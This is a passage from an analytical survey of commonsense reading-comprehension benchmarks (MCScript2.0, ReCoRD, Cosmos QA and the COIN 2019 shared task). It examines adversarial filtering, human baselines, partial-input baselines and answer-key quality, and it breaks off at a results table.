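TriAN scored 0.80 on MCScript and 0.72 on MCScript2.0, a drop of eight points, according to the tables in Ostermann and colleagues' paper. In the text, they write that the drop was 12%. The tables are the better guide because both scores come from a single network trained in the same way. The 12% may come from a comparison with the 84% that Yuanfudao scored in the contest using nine networks and additional pretraining.

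The 90 new scenarios don't explain the drop, since the models did equally well on old and new ones. The other possible causes were the new questions and the new way of choosing answers. To separate the two, the researchers made another version of MCScript2.0 with the answer selection from MCScript. The new way of choosing answers accounted for about two thirds of TriAN's eight-point drop, or five to six points, and the new questions for the other two or three.

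This estimate is rough because the alternative version changed the correct answers as well as the incorrect ones, so it does not isolate the filter's effect. It also depends on which drop the researchers divided into thirds. If it was the drop from 84% to 72%, TriAN would have scored about 80% without filtering, the same as the single network scored on MCScript, so the new questions would have been no harder for it than the old ones. In either case, the deleted sentences, the main idea behind the new dataset, lowered TriAN's score less than the choice of wrong answers did.

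### Using one of the tested models as the filter

The logistic regression lost 18 points between the two datasets, while the attentive reader lost seven and TriAN eight. It went from seven points ahead of the attentive reader on MCScript to four points behind on MCScript2.0. The researchers attribute its low score to its use as the filter for choosing answers. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls scoring models on items chosen with their own outputs "a form of circular analysis". The 61% is therefore a poor measure of the test's difficulty. The fall in the other two models' scores is better evidence, because neither was used to choose the answers.

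Later work found the same problem with other tests. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing test sets against each of 18 pretrained models. Stronger filter models produced tests that were harder for nearly all models. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter used the same pretrained model. Human annotators had also disagreed about the answers to a disproportionate number of the remaining questions.

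Their method removes whole questions, whereas the MCScript2.0 filter keeps every question and changes only its wrong answer, so the disagreement takes a different form. If a filter selects whichever wrong answer seems most likely to be correct, it will sometimes pick one that is correct, or at least defensible. This may be one reason the student assistants had to replace 2,977 incorrect answers. The replacements could also help explain why the logistic regression scored 61% on the finished test after filtering had pushed its score close to 50%.

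Filtering questions with one model also offers little protection against a stronger one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-choice questions from the examinations for Ukrainian judges and removed those that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the choices alone. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, a stronger model that was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

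The filter for MCScript2.0 was far weaker than Haiku. It used only word patterns, word overlap and lengths, so it could have missed any regularity in the wrong answers that these features don't capture. Before the end of 2019 a pretrained model scored 90.6% on the test, perhaps by inference, by using such regularities, or both. MITRE had measured how well a model could do on MCScript without the stories. Ostermann and colleagues report no such baseline for MCScript2.0, so their results do not show how many of its questions a model could answer without reading the stories.

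### "When" and "how long"

In the contest report, Ostermann and colleagues break the scores down by the first word of the question. These are the percentages for the three baselines:

| | What | When | Where | Who | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.4 | 54.6 | 57.3 | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Attentive reader | 70.0 | 57.8 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 72.6 |
| TriAN | 74.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 80.1 |

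"When" questions were the hardest for all three. A story usually mentions an event only once, so deleting that sentence removes the event, while people and objects tend to come up more than once. In a story about setting the table for 13 or 14 guests, one question asks who the plate and cup are for. The sentence it was based on is deleted, but the story still mentions the guests. Another question asks when they brought the items to the table, with "after counting them" and "after placing them on the table" as choices, and the reader has to supply the order. More than 60% of "when" questions are script-based, compared with fewer than half of "what" questions.

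The choices for a "when" question may also differ very little. One story about buying petrol comes with the question "When did they put the nozzle in their tank?" and the answers "before filling up with gas" and "after filling up with gas". Only the first word differs, so counting shared words cannot separate them. Many of TriAN's mistakes were on questions like this about the usual order of events. ConceptNet may have been more useful for "what" and "who" questions, because it contains a lot about objects, people and how they are related.

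"How" questions were the easiest for all three models, even though more than 60% of them are script-based too. Many ask for a number that is still in the story, such as how many slices someone put on the paper plate. Others ask how long an activity usually takes. As in MCScript, most of the stories cover a short time, so a model can memorise these answers from the training questions.

The new procedure made such questions likely because it had workers write questions about time. Filtering could do little about them, since if all the wrong answers workers had written for a question were implausibly long, there was no plausible one to choose. So a correct answer to a script-based "how long" question is weak evidence of inference, even though the workers who labelled the question had to infer the answer.

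### What a deleted sentence tests

The questions in MCScript2.0 supply most of the deleted event, partly because the researchers had asked workers to repeat the relevant details, so a reader never has to notice that an event is missing. In the cake question, the reader learns that the pan went into the oven and has to work out only where this step belongs in the sequence. A question about a noun phrase gives the event and asks for one person or object in it. Max has a harder task in the restaurant example, where he works out without prompting that Rachel must have paid.

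The correct answers come from workers who had read only the shortened story, not from the deleted sentences. The researchers used the answer these workers gave most often, so the correct answer is what people expect to have happened, which may not be what did happen. Suppose the campers in a story cook on a gas stove, and the only sentence that mentions the stove is deleted. Asked what the campers cooked dinner on, most workers would probably write "a campfire", and that would become the correct answer. Where the workers had no clear expectation, they would tend to label the question impossible to answer, as they did with 6,457 questions. As a result, the test leaves out many of the details that nobody could have predicted.

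This is defensible for measuring script knowledge, which consists of such expectations. Max's belief that Rachel paid could also be wrong, if a friend had treated her. Being compared with other people's expectations also helps explain why the student assistants scored 97%. But a system could do well on the script-based questions by recognising the scenario and always choosing the most typical answer, ignoring the rest of the story. A high score on them is therefore much stronger evidence that a system has typical knowledge of everyday activities than that it combined this knowledge with the particular story.

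In *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts*, Wanzare, Roth and Pinkal (2019), two of whom were among the dataset's three builders, call crowd-written stories of this kind unnatural because they are so explicit and keep to a single scenario. They contrast them with a blog post about a meal in Hong Kong, which lists the dishes and drinks but never mentions finding a table, ordering or the waiter. Ordinary writers leave out steps that readers can fill in, while people telling a story as if to a child include them. Deleting every fourth sentence removes some of these steps, so although the gaps are artificial, many fall on the sort of event that an ordinary writer would have skipped.

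Even with sentences deleted, MCScript2.0 stories are easier to work with because nearly everything in a story belongs to one scenario, which leaves a system less to work out. Wanzare and colleagues had annotators mark which of the same 200 scenarios came up in 504 blog stories, and 44% of the stories referred to at least two. The share may be different among blog posts in general, because they chose stories that seemed close to their scenarios and some of the scenarios overlap. They also trained a system on MCScript stories to identify the scenario behind each sentence of the blog stories. It reached an F1 of 43%, and its most common mistakes were between related activities, such as going on vacation and visiting sights.

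## ReCoRD: missing names in news stories

Crowd workers wrote the stories, questions and answers in both MCScript tests, and many of the tests' weaknesses came from how the workers wrote them. Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research built ReCoRD (Reading Comprehension with Commonsense Reasoning Dataset) from CNN and Daily Mail news articles, so none of its text was written for a test. The reader sees the start of an article and a query, which is a later sentence with one name missing, and has to restore the name. People restored it 91.3% of the time, and the best of the original models did so 45.4% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the queries, first with a reading model and then with crowd workers.

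### Choosing the most likely name

The first example in the ReCoRD paper is a CNN story about a lawsuit over the Led Zeppelin song "Stairway to Heaven". The estate of the musician Randy California is suing the band's surviving members and their record label, alleging that the band took the song from "Taurus", a single by the 1960s band Spirit, in which California played lead guitar. Three bullet points by the news editors follow the story, and one mentions that the suit claims similarities between two songs. The query is a sentence from the part of the article that the reader does not see. According to the suit, parts of "Stairway to Heaven" "sound almost identical to significant portions of 'X'". The reader has to replace X with the missing name, "Taurus".

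Zhang and colleagues define the task by applying their general definition of common sense to names:

e* = argmax P(Q(e) | p, M), taken over all e in E

In that definition, p is the passage, M is the machine, E is the set of names marked in the passage, and Q(e) is the query with the name e in its gap. Argmax means that the machine picks e*, the name that makes the completed sentence most probable. In the example, it would compare "identical to significant portions of 'Taurus'" with the same sentence about "Spirit", "Jimmy Page" and every other marked name.

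Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice requires common sense because the passage never describes how the songs sound. The reader has to know that if people claim two songs are similar, parts of them probably sound almost the same.

### From 170,000 articles to 120,730 queries

News articles suit this task because their opening paragraphs usually summarise an event and the rest gives details and consequences. Zhang and colleagues took their passages from the opening and their queries from the rest.

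ReCoRD draws on 148,000 articles sampled from the collection behind the CNN/Daily Mail test and 22,000 others downloaded separately to guard against cheating. Each query is a sentence from a published article with a name removed, and anyone could download the older collection, so a team could look up the missing name there.

Software marked the names in each article and linked the different mentions of the same person or thing. The opening paragraphs and the bullet points became the passage if the opening had at least 100 tokens and four different names. A sentence from the rest of the article could become a query if it met these conditions:

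- It had at least ten tokens and was not a question.
- It shared no run of three words with the passage, so that it was unlikely to repeat or closely paraphrase it.
- It contained at least one name, and the passage mentioned every person or thing that it named.

The program then replaced one name with X, and every mention of that person or thing in the passage became a reference answer. This produced 770,000 queries.

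The correct answer in ReCoRD is the name the journalist wrote, which readers may not be able to work out from the article's opening paragraphs. In MCScript2.0, people can nearly always find the correct answer because it is the one most workers expected. Zhang and colleagues filtered the ReCoRD queries twice to remove those that no reader could answer and those so easy that a system could answer them by matching words.

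To remove the easy queries, the researchers used SAN (Stochastic Answer Network), one of the best reading models of the time. They divided the queries into five parts and tested SAN on each part after training it on the other four. They discarded the 68% of queries that SAN answered correctly and kept the 244,000 that it got wrong.

They then showed each remaining query to a crowd worker, who could guess if the answer was not obvious. Workers chose a correct name for about half of the queries (122,000), and the researchers discarded the rest. They also blocked 51 of the 2,257 workers for accuracy below 20% and had others redo their work. About 100,000 of the remaining queries became the training set. A second worker answered each of the other 22,000, and the researchers kept 20,000 that both workers answered correctly for the development and test sets.

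| Stage | Queries left |
|---|---|
| Queries generated from the articles | 770,000 |
| After dropping those that SAN answered correctly | 244,000 |
| After dropping those that a worker answered wrongly | 122,000 |
| Final dataset | 120,730 |

The final dataset has 100,730 training queries, 10,000 development queries and 10,000 test queries. All the training queries come from the older collection, while about 70% of the development and test queries come from the newly downloaded articles.

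### The original scores

Zhang and colleagues tested several models on ReCoRD. To measure human performance, they had one more worker answer each development and test query. These are the test results in percent:

| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 45.4 | 46.7 |
| SAN | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| DocQA | 38.5 | 39.8 |
| QANet | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| ASReader | 29.8 | 30.4 |
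| Random choice of a name | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| Language model | 17.6 | 18.2 |

DocQA, SAN and QANet are neural networks that search the whole passage for an answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not give them the list of candidate names. About 6% of the answers from DocQA and QANet were not candidates, so restricting these two models to the candidates could add at most about six points. ASReader, which chooses only among the candidates, did worse than all three.

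ELMo is a language model pretrained on text outside ReCoRD's training set, which gives it general knowledge of language. It represents each word according to the sentence it appears in. Adding it to DocQA raised exact match by seven points, more than the differences among DocQA, SAN and QANet without it.

The language model in the last row follows the formula most directly. It puts each name into the gap, computes the probability of the passage and query together, and picks the name with the highest probability. The same method had recently achieved the best results on the Winograd Schema Challenge, but on ReCoRD it did no better than guessing. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who suggested that the model lacked knowledge of the subject matter. The filtering may also have lowered the model's score. If SAN had already answered most of the queries where the most natural name was the right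 one, a model that always picks the most natural name would do badly on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues report no partial-input baseline, so it is unknown how much of the 45.4% a system could get by picking a prominent name from the passage.

### How many queries need common sense

Zhang and colleagues sorted 100 development queries by hand. They judged that 75 needed common sense, 10 could be answered from a partial clue such as a shared word, 6 needed several sentences of the passage, 3 paraphrased a sentence in it, and 6 were ambiguous. They then divided the 75 commonsense queries into four kinds, whose shares add up to more than 100% because one query can belong to several kinds.

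| Kind of common sense | Share of the 75 | Knowledge the builders give for their example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual knowledge (properties of things) | 49.3% | A person hanging among eerily lit pillars of ice looks like a scene from a science fiction film |
| Causal reasoning | 32.0% | Someone who steals a car may go to jail |
| Naive psychology (how people react to events) | 28.0% | Someone who takes a rare opportunity will be happy about it |
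| Other, such as social norms | 12.0% | People who meet for the first time introduce themselves |

A reader doesn't necessarily need this common knowledge to choose the right name. The example of a social norm comes from a story about Sarah Milne, a Glasgow artist who put up a poster to find a stranger she had seen on a beach in New Zealand. One of the bullet points identifies him as William Scott Chalmers. In the query, Mr Chalmers walks over to Milne with a bottle of champagne and says "Hello, I'm X". Because the query gives the speaker's surname, a reader who understands "I'm" only has to find his full name in the passage, and knowing the custom of introducing oneself adds little.

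DocQA answered this query with "New Zealand", while DocQA with ELMo got it right. Zhang and colleagues explain that ELMo had learned that "I'm" usually comes before a person's name, which ruled out a place. This knowledge is more about English usage than about meeting strangers.

Another of the commonsense examples is a tennis report in which Daniela Hantuchova beat Venus Williams 6-2 5-7 6-2. In the query, Hantuchova won the first set and led the second 4-2 "before X hit her stride". A reader who knows tennis can infer from the second-set score that Williams recovered. But the query also mentions Williams's serve, so it identifies both players. Since Hantuchova was already winning, a reader who knows nothing about tennis scores would probably choose Williams too.

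The Led Zeppelin query has the same weakness. X must be a piece of music, because portions of it sound like parts of a song. The passage names only two songs, and "Stairway to Heaven" is already in the query.

In these examples, the everyday fact explains why the completed sentence is plausible, but the reader can identify the name without it. The missing item in ReCoRD is always the name of a person, place or thing, so common sense matters only when it helps to tell the candidates apart. In the camping question from MCScript2.0, by contrast, the choice between a cooler and a sleeping bag depends on knowing what each is for.

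Even the sample item in the workers' instructions involved working out who a sentence referred to. It came from a story about Chad Johnson, an American football player once known as "Chad Ochocinco", and the query was "He changed his name back to X after the two were married last July". According to the explanation, "he" must be Johnson, the only person in the story who had used another name.

### A second count

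These are only a few printed examples, and the other queries may be better. In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) classified 50 randomly chosen development queries using their own categories. In 31 (62%), the reader could take the answer directly from the passage. In 17 (34%), the passage did not contain enough information, and the reader could find the answer only by ruling out the other names. Two needed reasoning about cause and effect.

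Schlegel and colleagues separately recorded whether each query needed knowledge from outside the passage, and 19 of the 50 did. Nine (18%) needed what they call intuitive knowledge, which is hard to write down as a set of facts and is the category closest to common sense. Twelve (24%) needed factual knowledge, for example about politics, law or geography, and two needed both kinds. In one query, calls to withdraw investment from Israel have grown because of its "continuing occupation of X territories", and the answer is "Palestinian". A reader of the news knows this, but it is a fact that someone could look up.

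The two analyses differ by much more than the small samples can explain. Zhang and colleagues appear to have counted a query as commonsense whenever they could state an everyday fact connecting it to the passage, even if that fact only bridged a difference in wording. Schlegel and colleagues counted differences in wording separately, and found synonyms or paraphrases in 25 queries. They also found that 26 queries required working out which words referred to the same person or thing, which fits the examples above.

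The lower figure has problems too. One person labelled all 50 queries, and a second labelled a fifth of them as a check. Their agreement on ReCoRD, an F1 of 0.73, was the lowest of the six tests they studied. Ruling out the wrong names may also take common sense that the annotators did not record. Common sense probably decides the answer in well under 75% of the queries.

### What the filters did to the gap

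People scored 46 points higher than the best model on ReCoRD, and Zhang and colleagues presented this as the distance between human and machine commonsense reading. The figures for SAN and the workers at each stage show how much the selection of queries contributed:

| Queries | SAN | People |
|---|---|---|
| All 770,000 | 68% | Not measured |
| The 244,000 that SAN got wrong | 0%, by selection | About 50% |
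| The 10,000 test queries | 39.8%, after new training | 91.3% |

The first filter removed every query that SAN could answer. SAN later scored 39.8% on the test set, partly because the researchers retrained it on harder queries and partly because workers had removed many queries that no system could be expected to answer. Retraining may also have raised SAN's score by teaching it to avoid the obvious choice, since the name it had first chosen was wrong in every remaining query.

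The workers' filter raised the human score. Workers answered about half of the unfiltered queries correctly. After one worker had answered correctly, the second got about 91% right (20,000 of 22,000), and the third, whose answers provide the human score, got 91.3%. If all the queries had been equally hard and workers had simply made mistakes half the time, the second and third workers would also have scored about 50%. The jump to 91% means the 244,000 queries were a mixture of some that nearly everyone could answer and others that hardly anyone could, and the filter kept mostly the first group.

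We can roughly estimate how people would have compared with SAN before any filtering. If they had correctly answered 91% of the queries that SAN solved, the same as their test-set score, and half of the rest, they would have scored about 78% on the full 770,000. That would have put them ten points ahead of SAN, compared with more than 50 on the final test set. If they had got only 77% of the queries that SAN solved, they would have tied with it. Nobody tested people on those queries, so the true figure is unknown, but the gap was almost certainly much smaller than after filtering.

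In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured how selecting items by human agreement affects scores on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Five crowd workers answered each item. The workers' majority answers averaged 87.1, and BERT averaged 80.5. On the items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. ReCoRD's selection was stricter in one respect, since workers had to agree with the answer key and not just with each other.

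Low pay may also have lowered the human score. The workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those who provided the human scores for several similar tests earned $23.75. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) suggest that such low pay may have led to careless answers. One strength of ReCoRD is that people answered all 10,000 test queries, whereas they answered only a sample on most of the other tests that Declerck and colleagues reviewed.

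Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous queries that passed both checks. One passage is about "ambiverts", people who are both outgoing and reserved, and it mentions two experts, Vanessa Van Edwards and Adam Grant. The query attributes a piece of advice for ambiverts to X. The answer is Grant, but nothing in the passage rules out Van Edwards. If two workers each choose at random between two names, both will be right a quarter of the time, so a quarter of such queries would pass. The next worker would then get about half of those wrong.

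The 91.3% is the score of poorly paid workers on queries that other workers had already answered correctly. A careful reader might well score higher on these 10,000 queries, and people would certainly score lower if a program removed names from news articles and nobody filtered the resulting queries. Later models exceeded 91.3%, but the figure doesn't measure how well people infer what news stories leave out.

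### Arguments for and against filtering

There are good reasons for both filters. Without the first, more than two thirds of ReCoRD would have been queries that an existing model could already answer, many of them presumably by matching words. Zhang and colleagues found only three paraphrases in their sample of 100, which they credit to this step. Without the second, the test would have contained many queries with no findable answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021) criticise adversarial filtering in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, but they also want test builders to remove mislabelled items and consider it simplest to discard ambiguous ones.

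The first filter made the second more necessary. Reading models tend to get a query wrong when its answer key is wrong or several answers are plausible, so keeping only SAN's errors concentrates such queries. Phang and colleagues ran into the same problem, which was worse with stronger filter models, and they warn that simple accuracy is a poor measure on such items. ReCoRD avoided much of this problem because people checked every query after the machine selection.

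Bowman and Dahl object to selecting items by what a model gets wrong, which they call "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It can remove items that test skills the task requires but the filter model already has. SAN solved about 526,000 of the 770,000 queries in ReCoRD, and the final test does not measure whether a new system can answer them. A system could beat SAN on ReCoRD and be worse at restoring names in ordinary news articles.

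They also point out that a new system can top the ranking without being better overall, just by making different mistakes from the filter model. The test leaves out the items that the filter model got right, so the new system's mistakes on those items aren't counted. This gives researchers a reason to build systems that are different rather than better.

Zhang and colleagues considered a related risk, that the test would be hard only for SAN. They argue that it isn't, because SAN scored about as well as the other strong models, and conclude that the queries SAN removed were easy for all of them. Filtering can't have hurt SAN as much as it hurt the logistic regression in MCScript2.0, since SAN still scored slightly higher than DocQA without ELMo. But Zhang and colleagues did not report the other models' scores on the unfiltered queries, so SAN may have had a larger lead before filtering.

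More recent work makes a small penalty for helping to select the items plausible. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* proves that a model that helped to select hard items scores no higher on them than on the items that would remain if an outside model had taken its place. The proof assumes that the answers used for the selection are also the ones scored, which is not true of ReCoRD because SAN was retrained before the test. SAN's 1.3-point lead over DocQA is small enough that a different filter could have reversed the order.

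Bowman and Dahl also argue that in cloze tests made from ordinary text, factual knowledge can easily matter more than understanding the language. Filters like ReCoRD's don't address this problem. SAN could remove queries that were easy to answer by matching text, and workers could remove those they couldn't answer, but neither step separated common sense from knowledge of the news. A query about "Palestinian territories" passes both filters if SAN answers it wrongly and the workers know enough about world affairs to answer it. Such queries may be among the easiest for a model trained on a large amount of news.

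## Cosmos QA: causes, motives and consequences in personal blogs

The answers in ReCoRD are always names, which leaves out much of what readers infer, such as why people did something or what will probably happen next. *Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) collects questions of this kind about personal blogs. Each of its 35,588 questions comes with a paragraph from a blog and four possible answers. People scored 94.0%, and the best of the original models scored 68.4%. A model that was never given the blogs scored 55.9%, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

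### Collecting the questions

To build Cosmos QA, researchers at the University of Illinois, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle started from over 1.6 million blog entries about everyday events. They cut the entries into paragraphs of 30 to 150 words and sampled one paragraph per entry. They deleted nothing from these paragraphs, so readers have to fill the gaps the bloggers left.

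Crowd workers read a paragraph and wrote up to two questions that needed common sense. For each question, they wrote one or two correct answers and three incorrect ones. The dataset's builders suggested asking about causes, effects, likely facts about people or things, and what would have happened if something had gone differently. They also advised workers to avoid the paragraph's words in correct answers, to use them freely in incorrect ones, and to keep all the answers similar in length and style. The advice seems to have worked, because the sliding window baseline, which matches words, scored 24.9%, no better than guessing.

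Three workers then checked each question. The builders kept it if at least two workers picked the intended answer and all three were satisfied with the paragraph, question and answers.

### Why the writer needs help getting dressed

In one paragraph, a blogger calls it "a very humbling experience" to need someone else's help every morning with clothes, shoes and hair. Every small task takes "an unprecedented amount of effort", which has made the blogger appreciate Dan even more. The blogger won't dwell on it ("I'm not dying after all") because friends are visiting. The question asks for a possible reason why the writer needed someone to dress him every morning:

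- The writer doesn't like putting effort into these tasks.
- The writer has a physical disability.
- The writer is bad at doing his own hair.
- None of the above choices.

The correct answer is the physical disability. Adults normally dress themselves, and the remark about not dying suggests a health problem. Dislike of effort doesn't fit someone who finds the situation humbling, and being bad at hair wouldn't explain the shoes. Unlike the correct answer, both of these repeat words from the paragraph.

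The word "unprecedented" suggests that the problem is new, so the writer may have an injury that will heal, such as a broken arm. "Physical disability" is the best of the answer options, but it may not be the best explanation. Someone who had not read the blog would probably choose it too, because it is clear from the question that the writer can't get dressed alone.

Another item depends more on the paragraph, which is about a hospital patient who took her own life. The question is what would have happened if the staff had done their job properly, and one wrong answer is that she would have reached the elevator faster with help. Huang and colleagues point out that this could seem right to someone who didn't know why she was taking the elevator.

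### "None of the above"

For 2,369 questions, at least two workers picked the intended answer, but at least one worker thought that the question needed no common sense or that people could answer it without the paragraph. The builders kept these questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". They also added this option as a wrong answer to a random 70% of the other 33,219 questions, replacing the incorrect answer that BERT scored as least likely to follow from the paragraph and the question.

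The option therefore appears in about 25,600 questions and is correct in 9% of them. A system that never chose it would get only 6.7% of all questions wrong for that reason, and would usually have three answers left to choose from. Guessing at random among the remaining answers would score about 29%.

Questions whose correct answer is "None of the above" also require a different judgment. In the other questions, the correct answer only has to be more plausible than the other three. "None of the above" is correct only if the other three are all implausible, but the workers had compared them with a better answer, which the builders then replaced with "None of the above". The second-best answer may still be reasonable, and Huang and colleagues describe no further check after the replacement.

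Such questions made up 8.7% of the development set but 14 of 100 errors sampled from the best original model's answers to it. This implies that the model got roughly half of them wrong, compared with about 30% of the others.

### How many questions need common sense

Cosmos QA reports that 93.8% of 500 questions classified by hand needed common sense. The sample excluded questions whose answer is "None of the above". The most common kinds were causes and effects of events (27.2%), facts about a situation (23.8%), motives (16.0%) and people's reactions (13.2%). Only 4.4% were about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

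Huang and colleagues compare the 93.8% of Cosmos QA questions that need common sense with 75% for ReCoRD and 27.4% for MCScript. The comparison is loose because the MCScript figure comes from crowd workers' labels and the other two from the builders' own judgement. Cosmos QA was also likely to have a high share because its builders had asked workers whether each question needed common sense and had turned the doubtful ones into "None of the above" questions. Still, more than 83% of the correct answers do not appear in the blogger's paragraph.

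### The original scores

These are some of the scores on the 7,000 test questions, in percent:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sliding window | 24.9 |
| Attentive reader | 44.4 |
| TriAN | 48.2 |
| GPT, fine-tuned | 54.4 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 67.1 |
| BERT with extra attention layers | 68.4 |
| People (200 questions) | 94.0 |

A single TriAN network scored 80% on MCScript and 72% on MCScript2.0, where guessing gives 50%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, TriAN reached 60% on MCScript, 44% on MCScript2.0 and 31% on Cosmos QA.

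BERT's lead over TriAN shows the value of pretraining on general text. More training questions would probably have helped much less, because BERT's score hardly rose after the first 15,000.

The human score of 94% is based on the majority answer of three workers to each of 200 questions. A single worker would probably have scored lower. If workers made mistakes independently, each would need an accuracy of only about 85% for the majority to reach 94%. The small number of questions also gives the score a margin of error of about three points. As in ReCoRD, other workers had already removed the questions on which people could not agree.

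### Answering without the blog

Huang and colleagues retrained BERT with parts of each item missing. The last column gives each version's gain over guessing (25% accuracy) as a share of the full model's gain.

| What BERT had | Test accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph, question and answers | 67.1% | 100% |
| Paragraph and answers | 64.5% | 94% |
| Question and answers | 55.9% | 73% |
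| Answers only | 40.3% | 36% |

Removing the question made little difference to accuracy. The dataset's creators explain that many questions follow a few patterns, such as asking what happens next, so a model can often guess the question from the paragraph and the answer choices.

Without the paragraph, BERT kept 73% of its gain, about the same share as models without the stories kept on MCScript. With only the answers it kept 36%, about half the share on MCScript. This suggests that the wrong answers in Cosmos QA are harder to recognise by their wording alone, and that most of what a model can do without the blog depends on matching answers to the question. This matching may rely on common sense, as in the question about getting dressed, which a model can answer without reading the blog if it knows why adults need help with their clothes.

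The pattern persisted with a stronger model. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained ELECTRA, a successor to BERT, and got 84.49% with the paragraph and 68.51% without it on the development set. The model without the paragraph again achieved 73% of the gain over chance. They then trained a version on English exam questions, without the exam texts, and tested it on Cosmos QA without the blogs. It scored 54.04%, though it had never seen a Cosmos QA question and so could not have learned regularities peculiar to the dataset. Liusie and colleagues attribute the result to general knowledge, but question writers may also share habits, such as how they make up wrong answers.

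The workers who checked the questions were supposed to catch any that people could answer without the paragraph. But they had the paragraph in front of them, and it is hard to judge whether a question can be answered without a paragraph one has just read.

### Later results

Models improved quickly after 2019. According to *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), RoBERTa scored 83.5% on the test set, and T5, a much larger model from Google, scored 90.3%. UNICORN, a version of T5 trained on several commonsense tests, scored 91.8%, about two points below the human score.

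These systems had all been trained on Cosmos QA questions. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested models without that training and gave them only five worked examples in the prompt. Qwen-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 91.52%, while Falcon-7B scored 24.98%. The study added two options to every question, "I don't know" and "None of the above", although most Cosmos QA questions already had the second.

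In 2019, Huang and colleagues trained BERT on exam questions alone, and it scored only 42.5%. Qwen-14B's score therefore weakens one explanation of high results, that models learn regularities in the training questions. It does not rule out contamination, because Ye and colleagues used 10,000 questions from the training and development sets, whose answers are public, unlike those of the test set. Exposure to the original blog entries would be less of a problem, since workers wrote the questions and answers later, though the rest of an entry might still reveal the blogger's reasons.

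The latest accuracy figure appears to be from September 2025, when Bo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, reported 92.25% for a small Qwen2.5 model after adjusting both its prompt and its weights. The same model scored 36.80% with a plain prompt and 84.80% with a better prompt and unchanged weights. Changing the prompt adds no knowledge of everyday life, so the 36.80% badly understates what the model could infer. Bo and colleagues scored answers by exact match, so with the plain prompt the model may have lost points only for the form of its answers.

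No results from 2024 on are strictly comparable with those on the leaderboard Ai2 hosted. Ai2 announced that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions, which leaves outsiders no obvious way to score a new model against the hidden test answers.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cosmos QA to test a method that returns a set of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. With Qwen3-8B, the sets contained an average of 1.25 of the six options, so the method usually returned only one answer.

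### When the key is the most plausible answer

The answers to MCScript's text-based questions and ReCoRD's queries are in a written text. Cosmos QA instead asks for likely reasons and consequences, which the bloggers usually never confirmed. An answer counts as correct if the worker who wrote the question thought so and at least two of three other workers agreed. Many questions have several reasonable answers. Workers were invited to write two correct answers, which were put into separate items so that no one would have to choose between them.

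Some of the published examples are debatable. In one, a blogger has thrown out a lot of old food, much of it from the previous year, and mentions that Dustin's parents like to drop off boxes of food. The question asks why the blogger most likely cleaned the cupboards. The correct answer is that more food was coming and they needed room. BERT chose "I was getting tired of having food in the house", which Huang and colleagues concede the paragraph could support. The most obvious reason, that the food was old, is not among the choices, so a careful reader might pick "None of the above".

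Another item is about a nurse who had no family or friends to help with childcare and found a daycare centre. Asked what would have happened if she had not found one, the model answered that she would leave the baby alone at home. The Cosmos QA paper says that this and the correct answer, finding a babysitter, "could be potentially correct", but that leaving a baby alone is unsafe. The danger is a good reason not to do it, but somewhat weaker evidence that she wouldn't. The item illustrates errors that conflict with human common sense, which made up 33 of the 100 errors examined.

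Huang and colleagues have some evidence that the questions usually have one main answer. They had GPT-2, an early text generator, write its own answers, and three workers marked the plausible ones. More than 84% of the answers that all three accepted meant the same as the dataset's correct answer. But requiring all three to agree favours obvious answers, and up to 16% of the accepted answers still meant something else.

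No published audit of Cosmos QA's answer key seems to exist. The closest is *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), which examined two similar tests, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Among the questions it flagged as possibly faulty, the two most common problems were ambiguity and answers that did not fit the question's meaning. People often disagree about common sense, so Cosmos QA probably has such questions too. The best models now score within about two points of humans, and a small share of debatable answers would be enough to explain the gap.

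## The COIN shared task of 2019

The shared task was part of COIN, a workshop on commonsense inference held in Hong Kong in November 2019. Task 1 used MCScript2.0, whose questions are about sentences deleted from a text, and task 2 used ReCoRD, in which systems fill in names missing from news stories. Five teams entered task 1, and one of them also entered task 2. The best system scored 90.6% on MCScript2.0 and 83.1% on ReCoRD, compared with 72% and 45% for the best of the original models and 97% and 91% for people.

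The COIN organisers encouraged teams to use any outside resources but kept the test data secret. Teams uploaded their systems, and the organisers ran them on the test questions. Every entry was a pretrained transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word based on the other words in the input. One such model, BERT, did not yet exist when teams competed on MCScript in early 2018.

### Results on the everyday stories

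Ostermann and colleagues report these scores for task 1, in percent:

| System | Pretrained model | Extra data or knowledge | All questions | Commonsense | Held-out scenarios |
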